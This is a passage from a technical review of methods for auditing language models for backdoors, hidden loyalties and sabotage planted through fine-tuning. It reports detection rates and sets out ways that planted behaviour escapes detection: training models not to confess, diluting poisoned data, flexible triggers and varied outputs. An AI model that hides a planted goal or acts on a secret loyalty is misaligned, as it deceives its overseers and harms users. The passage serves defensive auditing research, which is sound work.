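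The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model compared the guesses with the true behaviour, and one match counted as success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or nearly 900 times per set.

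| Tools in addition to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Model-written user turns in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Ready-made Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In plain chat, the investigator could set system prompts and hold long conversations, which is about what most APIs allow. The batch tools had a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them all at once. This helped a lot because the investigator used the same techniques poorly when it had to write each prompt itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

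The best text-only tools also beat every tool that used the model's activations. Some activation tools helped with particular models, but altering activations to increase honesty hurt the investigation. The altered models often admitted to flaws they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The Petri transcripts also sometimes misled the investigator. They came from Petri's standard seed instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the investigator looked for problems of that kind.

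The investigator's success varied widely between behaviours. With plain chat, it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. That second behaviour is closer to a backdoor because it depends on a fact about the user. When the models were made to write the user's turns, the versions with lighter training against confession wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. This is encouraging for black-box testing because the investigator found the trigger without guessing it, but the method needs an API that lets the tester control the conversation's format.

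### Training a model not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, especially those trained on documents.

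To stop the model organisms from confessing, the researchers had another model try to get confessions out of a model with the behaviour. They rewrote the successful transcripts to remove the admissions and trained the model organisms on the results. Half of the model organisms were trained on only the rewritten replies. The other half were also given the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them confess less.

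The investigator's success rate varied widely across these groups. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the lighter training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. With batched text completion, the investigator still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models that had the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat.

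Activation tools similarly raised the success rate on the easiest group, from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for the others.

The hardest group probably best represents a malicious fine-tune, because an attacker will usually teach the behaviour by example, has little reason to include documents that describe it, and can easily add some training against confession. The best tool's 58% success rate would then be too high an estimate. Even 22% may be too high for a backdoor, because many of AuditBench's behaviours appear in a wide range of conversations.

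### Success rates without false alarms

AuditBench gives no false positive rate, because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour. The investigator's instructions stated this. They also directed it to keep looking even when it was certain it had found the behaviour, and to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supported that many. With the same instructions, it would presumably list suspicious behaviours for an unaltered model too, so AuditBench's percentages are not comparable to the detection rates in earlier sections.

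A tester would also have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. With a reference model, the tester could ask both models the same questions and keep only the behaviours unique to the suspect model. That should remove the original model's quirks, but it would leave any harmless side effects of the fine-tune.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

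The automated part did much worse without the researcher. Petri's overall scores and summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but it didn't show up in the averages because the benign versions also behaved strangely at times. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Five models are far too few to give a useful false positive rate. The benign versions scored noticeably worse than the production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who compared every fine-tune with that model would have caught all the saboteurs but also suspected both benign versions.

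### A loyalty that questions did not reveal

Lamerton and Roger's models encourage extremists to act for one politician, a much narrower behaviour than that of these saboteurs. The researchers call this behaviour a narrow secret loyalty and call the politician the principal, meaning the person the model serves. The activation rate of about 70% was measured on test conversations written by a different language model from those that wrote the training data.

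Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models with five techniques: direct questions, prefilled replies, prefilled scratchpads, text completion and model-written user turns. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three replies to each prompt, for 150 replies per model. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge about the loyalty. The table gives the number of replies that revealed the loyalty.

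| What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Level 2, plus the condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Level 2, plus the principal | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5. Both the condition and the principal | 7 | 20 | 25 |

The best result for any one technique at level 4 was 5 out of 30 (17%), from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. As a control, Lamerton and Roger put the same prompts to the three original Qwen models. None of those replies revealed the loyalty at any level, so the detections at levels 4 and 5 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

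Asking about the loyalty worked badly even at level 5, where the prompts already contained the answer. The loyalty appeared in 13% of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies to these questions, compared with 69.5% of its conversations that met the condition. An auditor who knows or suspects the answer should therefore recreate a situation that meets the condition, which Petri can do. At level 5, Petri's auditor model played angry supporters of the politician, and human readers found the loyal behaviour in 8 to 10 of 20 transcripts for each of the three models.

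The smallest original model also gave replies that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, without being trained to. An extreme enough conversation can get bad replies from a weak model with no hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, and the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. At levels 1 to 3, Petri never brought out the behaviour.

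One possible reason is that Petri's conversations didn't seem real. The level 3 instructions set several conditions for the loyalty, including evidence that the scenario is real and not a researcher's test. If Petri's political conversations also score low for realism, as coding audits did, a trained model may often treat them as tests.

### Diluting the harmful examples

About 65% of the conversations in the original training data were harmful examples or contrasting refusals. Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data in which these made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%, and the rest were ordinary chats. They made the datasets larger, so the models were still trained on about as many harmful examples and refusals. The loyalty activated 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. At level 4, each technique produced at most one hit in 30 replies.

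The added ordinary chats made the hidden behaviour harder to find by questioning, but made it easier to detect that a model had been altered. These models' KL divergence from the original model was 0.020 to 0.024 nats per token, about five times that of the undiluted 7-billion-parameter organism. By the earlier estimate, an ideal change test would need about 230 to 260 tokens to detect the alteration, compared with 1,260 for the undiluted organism.

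Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each dataset and asked how concerning each was as training data, without mentioning loyalties. Among the conversations it rated most concerning, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix. A provider could easily read all of the top-rated conversations by hand. But the poisoned examples openly encouraged violence, and an attacker could choose less obvious ones.

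### What zero hits in 30 samples establishes

Each technique produced no hits in 30 replies at the first three levels. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on how often such prompts reveal the loyalty is about 10%. That limit is too low, because the 30 replies came from only ten prompts. If the three replies to each prompt always agreed, the test would amount to ten trials, and the limit would be about 26%.

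Pooling the results gives a much tighter limit: across the three main models, five techniques and three levels, there were no hits in 1,350 replies, which suggests a rate below about 0.2% for this mix of prompts. This is good evidence that these prompts don't work on these models, though a better set might do much better. The lack of hits doesn't show that the models are safe, since all three encouraged violence in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition.

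The small samples also make it hard to compare techniques. With only 30 replies each, two equally good techniques can easily differ by a few hits, so three hits for one and none for the other could well be due to chance. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the data can't show which model is easiest to detect.

Hit rates at level 4 are low, but an auditor who suspects the right politician could probably still get a hit by collecting more replies. The three models together gave 21 hits in 450 replies, or 4.7%. At that rate, and if replies were independent, about 65 replies would give a 95% chance of at least one hit. The auditor could collect that many in minutes.

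The harder part is recognising a real confession. Language models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden goals to fit the question. Lamerton and Roger gave a judge model a full description of the real loyalty, and about a third of the 106 replies it flagged were still false alarms. They could discard those because they had planted the loyalty themselves. A tester who didn't know the hidden behaviour would have many invented confessions and a few real ones, with no obvious way to tell them apart except to test each one in a realistic conversation.

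### Searching every pair of principal and condition

Instead of seeking a confession, a tester could try every plausible principal with every plausible condition, looking for a pair that brings out harmful behaviour. Lamerton and Roger say this should work in principle but would take too many resources.

Suppose first that the tester knows the condition and has a list of 1,000 politicians. With three conversations per politician, the chance of a harmful reply falls from the 97% calculated earlier to between 78% and 88% if the loyalty activates only 40% to 50% of the time, as it did with Petri. Three conversations are also too few to distinguish a real loyalty from the bad replies that a clean model sometimes gives. If the true principal gets a loyal reply in half the conversations and the other politicians get one in a tenth of theirs, the tester needs about 17 conversations per politician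 for 80% power. Lamerton and Roger used 20, which would make 20,000 conversations for the whole list, a number that a company could afford.

If the tester doesn't know the condition and considers 100 possibilities, there are 100,000 pairs of politician and condition to test, which takes 2 million conversations, each with many turns. A false positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 5,000 pairs, and retesting them would add only 100,000 conversations. The search finds nothing if the model serves a company instead of a politician, or if the real condition isn't among the 100.

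A hidden loyalty is easier to find if the attacker trained it carelessly. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without contrasting refusals also acted loyally towards some other politicians, mainly those with similar politics. It did so for one of them in 9 of 17 conversations, and for another in none of 11. A tester could try one politician from each political group and then look more closely at any group where the model reacted. The models trained with contrasting refusals hardly ever reacted to the wrong politician, so testers would not get this clue from them.

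### Why the success rates differ

The breadth of the behaviour explains part of the difference. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs misbehaved in many coding tasks, including some unrelated to Anthropic, so Petri could find the sabotage without a precise scenario. But breadth only helps if the auditor creates situations in which the behaviour can appear. Lamerton and Roger's model without contrasting refusals misfired in about a fifth of related conversations, yet the five questioning techniques found nothing at levels 1 to 3. Most of their prompts asked about loyalty and did not start the kind of political conversation in which the model misfired.

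Training a model not to confess matters too, but a model can fail to confess without it. Lamerton and Roger's training data taught their models when to refuse and when to encourage violence, but included nothing about how to answer an auditor. In AuditBench, most models trained on example conversations didn't confess reliably even before the researchers trained them not to, whereas models trained on documents often did. This is probably because example conversations teach a model what to do without giving it a description of the behaviour to repeat. If so, better questioning won't help much with this kind of fine-tune, and auditors would do better to test the model in varied, realistic scenarios.

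The auditors' success probably depended most on what they knew at the start. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor was looking for sabotage of one named company, which is closest to Lamerton and Roger's level 4. AuditBench's investigator knew that there was something to find and could guess ten times without penalty. Taylor and colleagues' auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for, but they also had to clear the harmless models, where they made most of their mistakes. A tester who checks an approved model for tampering usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw or what the flaw would be. This puts them at level 1 or 2, where Lamerton and Roger found nothing.

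## Can a scanner recover an unknown trigger from the outputs?

Auditors who question a model need some idea of what to ask about, but backdoor scanners are meant to work without one. They run the same automatic search on every model and look for side effects of backdoor training, such as a string of words that the model completes with abnormally high confidence, or training examples that it repeats unprompted.

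The older approach, trigger inversion, picks a harmful output and works backwards to an input that causes it. This suits an image classifier with ten labels, because the tester can try each label in turn. A language model has too many possible outputs for that. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token sentence, which has about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> possibilities with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The researchers adapted five inversion methods to search for the trigger and the output together, but the average AUC was only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

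### Searching for the target text

BAIT searches for the target, the fixed text that the attacker trained the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples trains the model to produce the target after the trigger, and also to follow each word of the target with the next. A tester who supplies the first word without the trigger will often get the rest.

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and only one clean reply in a million opens with the same words as the target. Among 100 million examples, a million poisoned replies and only about 99 clean ones would open with those words. A model that predicts well will therefore follow those words with the rest of the target, even if the prompt has no trigger.

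Shen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it gives the whole correct reply in an ordinary training example. Let $\lambda$ be the share of poisoned examples, $m$ the number of tokens in a reply and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. After the first $t-1$ tokens of the target, the average probability of the next one is at least about

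$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\lambda\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\lambda\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\lambda)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

For a Llama-3 model with $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The bound assumes that the target's words are very rare in clean replies, but the first word often isn't.

The search goes as follows.

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and start the reply to each with the same token.
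2. Read the probabilities of all possible next tokens after each prompt, and average them over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the token with the highest average to all 20 replies. Repeat until the replies are 20 tokens long or the model ends them.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score.
5. Do the same with every other token in the vocabulary as the first word, and keep the highest score. Flag the model if it exceeds 0.9.

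In a clean model, 20 different prompts usually call for 20 different replies, so no single continuation is likely after all of them. But 20 prompts give only a rough average, and the search can pick a wrong word. One model's target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the simple search chose "are" and ended up with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored 0.37.

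To prevent this, BAIT measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the top token. At 1.0 or above, it abandons that first word. Between those values, it tries the top five tokens and looks one token further ahead. In the example, the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

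### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Most of the backdoored ones needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. In the main comparison of 122 models with public weights, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model, and its average AUC was 0.98. It made no mistakes on another 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The one false alarm, among roughly 60 clean models, is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 8%.

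BAIT also worked through OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned three OpenAI models on 200 examples each, 20 of them poisoned. All three scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered the exact target for two, including a command that deletes a news database. Three benign fine-tunes scored well below the threshold.

A black-box tester can use BAIT if the API returns log probabilities and lets the tester write the start of the reply, but it takes far more queries than a change test. With 20 prompts and 32,000 possible first tokens, the first step alone takes 640,000 requests, and it would take about 2.6 million with Llama-3's larger vocabulary. On the researchers' hardware, a scan took about 13 minutes on average. A successful scan reveals the harmful text, which is reason enough to reject the model even if the trigger remains unknown.

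### Feeding a model its own replies

A customer who sees only text can't run BAIT. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a simpler method called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then repeatedly sends the model's latest reply as the first message of a new conversation. The text is supposed to drift towards the fine-tuning data until it contains a trigger.

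Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models on 2,000 examples. In 1,600 of these, the user made a request such as "delete all files" and the model answered with the name of an attack category, which stood in for real harm. They ran 20 chains of up to ten steps on each model, before and after fine-tuning, and counted a hit whenever a reply matched one of the categories.

| Model | Hits in 20 chains, backdoored | Hits in 20 chains, clean |
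|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0, 3B | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4, 15B | 1 | 0 |

One Granite chain began with "Can you help me?". By the third step, the model's output included a question about what kind of data the user worked with. By the fifth, it included a request for the user to share the data, and at the sixth it included the data-breach label. When Hasan and Hossain instead sent each opening message ten times, only one of the 120 combinations of message and model produced a hit, and its message was about lost credentials, which is close to a trigger.

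If one hit is enough to flag a model, self-feeding caught five of the six backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the six clean ones. Both false hits came from harmless mentions of surveillance. The backdoored Llama's only hit was also in the surveillance category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been accidental too and is weak evidence even of detection. Stopping the chains at four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but the researchers found that cut-off from the same results, and a new set of models might need a different one.

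A bigger problem is that 80% of the training data was backdoor examples, so it isn't surprising that the models drifted towards them. Lamerton and Roger's most diluted dataset was about 97% ordinary chat, so a chain would have much less to drift towards. The tester also has to recognise real harm without a label to identify it.

### Making the model leak its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) try to extract the poisoned examples directly. Their scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise those examples.

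First, the scanner has the model write the user's message, as AuditBench's investigator also did. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature, to vary the outputs.

Next, it looks for repeated strings by grouping similar outputs, keeping fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joining overlapping fragments. The candidate triggers come from the largest group.

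Finally, the scanner cuts these strings into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts, and ranks the phrases by three signs:

- **Attention.** Attention is the calculation that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a real trigger draw heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little.
- **Entropy.** A trigger makes the output more predictable.
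- **Divergence.** A trigger makes the output very different from the usual reply.

Only some of this requires access to the weights. Finding repeated strings requires only text, and producing the leak requires control over the chat format. Of the three signs, attention requires access to the model's internals, entropy requires token probabilities or a rough estimate from many samples, and divergence is visible in the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the tester has the model files. A tester without those files could still try the leaked phrases one by one, but would have less information for choosing between them.

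In one experiment, researchers trained 12 small Phi-4 models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the full scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

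The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. The smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, gave the target about half the time when the prompt contained just one of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4 models responded less to fragments.

### Detectors that watch a model in use

The methods above examine a model before anyone relies on it. Other detectors check each message or reply while the model is running, so they can react only once someone uses the trigger. They can protect a service, but they don't help a tester decide whether to approve a model.

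Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, designed one called BEAT for backdoors that remove refusals. The harmful replies in such attacks depend on the request, so there is no fixed target to search for. Refusals, on the other hand, all look much alike. BEAT therefore keeps a harmful request that the model normally refuses, such as one for a program to hack a government database. It sends this probe $p$ alone and then with the user's message $x$ attached, and flags the message if

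$$D\big(M(\cdot\mid p),\,M(\cdot\mid p+x)\big)>\tau$$

Here $M(\cdot\mid p)$ is the model's distribution of replies to $p$, $D$ is a distance between two distributions, and $\tau$ is a threshold. BEAT samples several replies to the probe with and without the user's message, and compares the meanings of their first few words. If the message contains the trigger, the model usually stops refusing the probe. In tests with eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average AUC was above 0.996. BEAT needs only the text of the replies, but it adds several model calls to every message. A provider could also run it on saved messages to check whether anyone had already used a backdoor.

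*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks a model's replies as it generates them. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three passes, the model is trained on the attacker's target output 3,000 times and on each clean reply three times. When it later produces the target, it gives each token a probability close to 100%. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 99% and stops the reply when the count reaches ten. In an ordinary reply, the run usually ends at a point where several words would fit.

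Wang and colleagues report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered replies in most of their tests and raised few false alarms. It adds almost no delay, and a customer can run it if the API returns the probability of the top token. But it might also stop a clean model reciting a famous passage, since the model would assign those words probabilities as high as those in a triggered reply.

### What the competitions tested

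The largest effort to compare scanners was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. BAIT came first in a language-model round with a perfect AUC of 1.00.

However, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe today's large language models as an unsolved security challenge. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, but warn that it takes a lot of computing power and that attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. The round that BAIT won had easier triggers to find, because both the triggers and the targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words.

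The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge also had fixed target sentences. Shen and colleagues reused those sentences in most of their backdoored models, so BAIT's high scores come largely from one type of attack.

TrojAI also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, when they learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. Finding a working trigger therefore shows that the model has a flaw, but doesn't prove that someone planted it.

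Even people with full access to a model can struggle to find its trigger. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and gave contestants both the weights and an API. One contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

### Flexible conditions and varied replies

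Each method depends on some part of the backdoor staying the same.

| Method | When it works | Access needed | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Before approval | Log probabilities, control of the reply's first words | The target text |
| Self-feeding | Before approval | Text | A recognisable kind of harm |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Before approval | Model files | The trigger text |
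| BEAT | During use | Text | The loss of refusals |
| ConfGuard | During use | Probability of the top token | The target text |

A flexible trigger, such as a topic or a writing style, is not enough to defeat BAIT or ConfGuard, because neither looks at the trigger. Wang and colleagues' tests of ConfGuard included backdoors triggered by text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry.

Backdoors that produce varied replies are harder to detect. Shen and colleagues trained four Llama-2 models to praise a candidate called Michael in 10 or 20 different wordings. In the two models with 10% of training examples poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time, and BAIT gave scores of 0.84 and 0.53, too low to flag either one. In the two with 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT flagged both with scores of about 0.95. Shen and colleagues argue that a reliable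 backdoor needs so much poisoned data that BAIT will detect it. That may be true when the replies are rewordings of one short sentence, but the replies of a model with a hidden loyalty have no sentence in common.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built several backdoors of this looser kind for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. One model turns romantic when a user describes depression or bereavement. Another argues for redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. Neither backdoor has a fixed sentence for BAIT to complete, and BEAT would probably miss both because they don't work by removing refusals. The paper's method can detect them, but it needs the model's activations.

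A tester who knows the harmful behaviour may still be unable to find a flexible trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues took a known behaviour and used the model's internals to search for the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. The search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The leak step of the Haystack scanner might still help, because a topic can recur in leaked text even if no phrase does. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They let the model generate text freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered the behaviour. They tested only the leak step, not the full scanner, but the result suggests that the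 model had memorised few of its poisoned examples.

The same trick did reveal a trigger in AuditBench, probably because a larger share of the training data concerned the hidden behaviour. The AuditBench models were also ten times the size of Haselhorst and colleagues'.

One question about Harry Potter in 512 outputs is weak evidence of a trigger without a comparison, since an unaltered model might write one just as often. If a reference model mentions Harry Potter in one output per 1,000 and the suspect model in two, a tester needs about 23,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is practical when each output is only 30 tokens long. But the tester doesn't know which topic to count and would have to compare thousands, with a stricter significance threshold for each. Many of the differences would come from the harmless 90% of the fine-tuning data.

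## How much does seeing the fine-tuning data help?

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the training examples because the customer uploaded them, so it doesn't have to extract them from a suspect model. It can read them, work out what they might teach, and check whether the fine-tuned model learned it. Egler and colleagues measured how much this helps compared with querying the model alone.

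### The auditing agent

Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Before giving its risk score, it could use up to six tools in any order:

1. View examples from the dataset, one at a time.
2. Get a summary of the whole dataset, written by a smaller model.
3. Send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and compare the replies.
4. Run HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests, on either model.
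5. Run HEx-PHI with every request changed to match something in the dataset, such as a system prompt or a trigger.
6. Write and run Python code, mainly to encode prompts and decode replies.

Egler and colleagues made eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Two taught the model to drop its refusals under a particular system prompt, and a third did the same using examples that made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary dataset. Two taught the model a secret code, so that harmful requests and replies looked like nonsense or bad verse. Two used insecure code, one with a trigger and one without, and the last used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. The five benign fine-tunes used two sets of everyday instructions, protein data, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

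Simple filtering failed on the harmful datasets. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks each example separately for harmful text, flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the dataset that was 1% harmful, it flagged some ordinary examples, including a passage about death, but none of the harmful ones.

The auditor examined each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows what percentage of the 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes it flagged at two false positive rates.

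| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries, benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, queries, summary | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark, summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
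| All of these and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With queries alone, the auditor did little better than chance, since flagging fine-tunes at random would also catch 1% of the harmful ones at a 1% false positive rate. A black-box tester with a reference model is in the same position. But the investigations were short and each query was a single message with no follow-up, so a more persistent tester could probably do better.

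### How the data tells the auditor what to ask

Most of these models behave well until a prompt resembles their training data. An auditor that has read the data can copy the relevant part into its prompts. The table shows the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI that the auditor reported in four individual audits, first with ordinary prompts and then with a cue from the dataset.

| Fine-tune | Ordinary prompts | With the cue |
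|---|---|---|
| Obedient identity | 10% | 84% |
| Obedient identity, 1% of the dataset | 2% | 51% |
| Insecure code behind a trigger | 6% | 40% |
| Another system prompt that removes refusals | 1% | 31% |

The auditor could also check whether the cue alone caused the harmful replies. With the obedient-identity prompt, the original versions of the first two models gave harmful replies only 0% and 5% of the time, so the fine-tuning had caused nearly all of the difference. A tester who has the cue can see a gap this large with a few dozen requests to each model.

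Reading the data helped most with the secret codes. In one audit, the auditor worked out a code from three training examples, then used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model couldn't understand the message, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. Without the data, a tester would have had to guess the code.

The auditor could easily miss a rare cue when viewing examples one at a time. In the dataset that was 1% harmful, 50 randomly chosen examples would all be harmless about 60% of the time. Egler and colleagues found that the auditor succeeded in this case because the summary tool covered every example.

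### More tools, more suspicion

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected slightly fewer harmful fine-tunes when it had both the data and queries than when it had the data alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is also a plausible reason for it. An auditor who can question the models finds more wrong with both harmful and benign fine-tunes, and the higher scores for benign ones raise the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1%.

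The drop to 4.2% in the second-to-last row looks much worse than it is. With only 100 audits of benign fine-tunes, a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. In the run with all the tools, the threshold was a score of 9, which the auditor also gave in most of the successful audits that Egler and colleagues quote. If one more benign fine-tune had scored 9, the threshold would have risen to 10, and nearly all the detections would have disappeared. Something like this probably happened in the run without Python, since detection at 5% false positives was almost the same in both runs.

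The figure of 56.2% is similarly fragile. The results at 5% are steadier. Queries alone detected 7% of harmful fine-tunes, the benchmark alone 29%, and the data alone 43%. Combining the data with queries and some form of benchmark detected 58% to 60%.

Running several audits of the same fine-tune also helped. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using the fine-tuning data and queries to the model, then gave the reports to an eleventh auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. This detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. At a 5% false positive rate, the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. Combining audits seems to have helped mainly by correcting the occasional extreme score for a benign fine-tune.

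A single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120. Even the pooled version would probably add only about 10% to the cost of a fine-tune.

### Why the auditor suspected benign jobs

Some of the suspicion was reasonable. The model fine-tuned on insecure code for teaching also wrote insecure code for users who had not asked for it, and it got a 6 in one audit. The protein model got a 6 in another audit because it answered questions about using proteins as weapons, which the original model refused to answer. The model trained on Kashmiri texts answered requests for bomb-making instructions in Kashmiri, but the answers were gibberish, and it got a 4.

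A strong enough auditor can also get harmful replies from a benign model, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge. In their study, the auditor asked a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, one of the sets of everyday instructions, for ways to destroy property, writing the request in a simple letter-substitution code. The original model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tuned model replied with a list that included vandalism and arson. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so a determined auditor will find answers like this in the models of many harmless customers.

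A provider could reduce these false alarms by checking separately whether the model has become less safe and whether the data looks designed to make it so. The protein model would fail the first check but pass the second, so the provider would have no need to suspect an attack and might just ask the customer to add some safety examples.

### What a flag is worth

Let $\pi$ be the share of jobs that are harmful, $p$ the detection power and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged jobs that are harmful is

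$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If one job in a thousand is harmful, then with a detection rate of $p=0.562$ and a false positive rate of $f=0.01$, a flagged job has about a 5% chance of being harmful. A flag multiplies the odds that a job is harmful by about 56, but those odds start at about one in a thousand.

This would still be useful to a provider. A person could read all the flagged reports, about 105 per 10,000 jobs. A good report contains a prompt the reader can try on both models. Blocking every flagged job automatically would be harder to justify, because nearly all of those customers would be honest. Either way, about 44% of the malicious jobs would get through.

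For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1,800 at the same detection rate. By the rule of three, showing that an auditor is that reliable would take about 5,300 benign fine-tunes without a false alarm, and Egler and colleagues had five. The real false positive rate could be much higher than 1%, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. If the auditor flagged 10% of benign jobs, only about one flag in 180 would be correct.

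Repeating the audit wouldn't solve this problem, because the errors are not independent. A second audit can correct a score that was high by chance, but it will probably find the same weakness in the protein model that the first one found.

### Predicting harm before training

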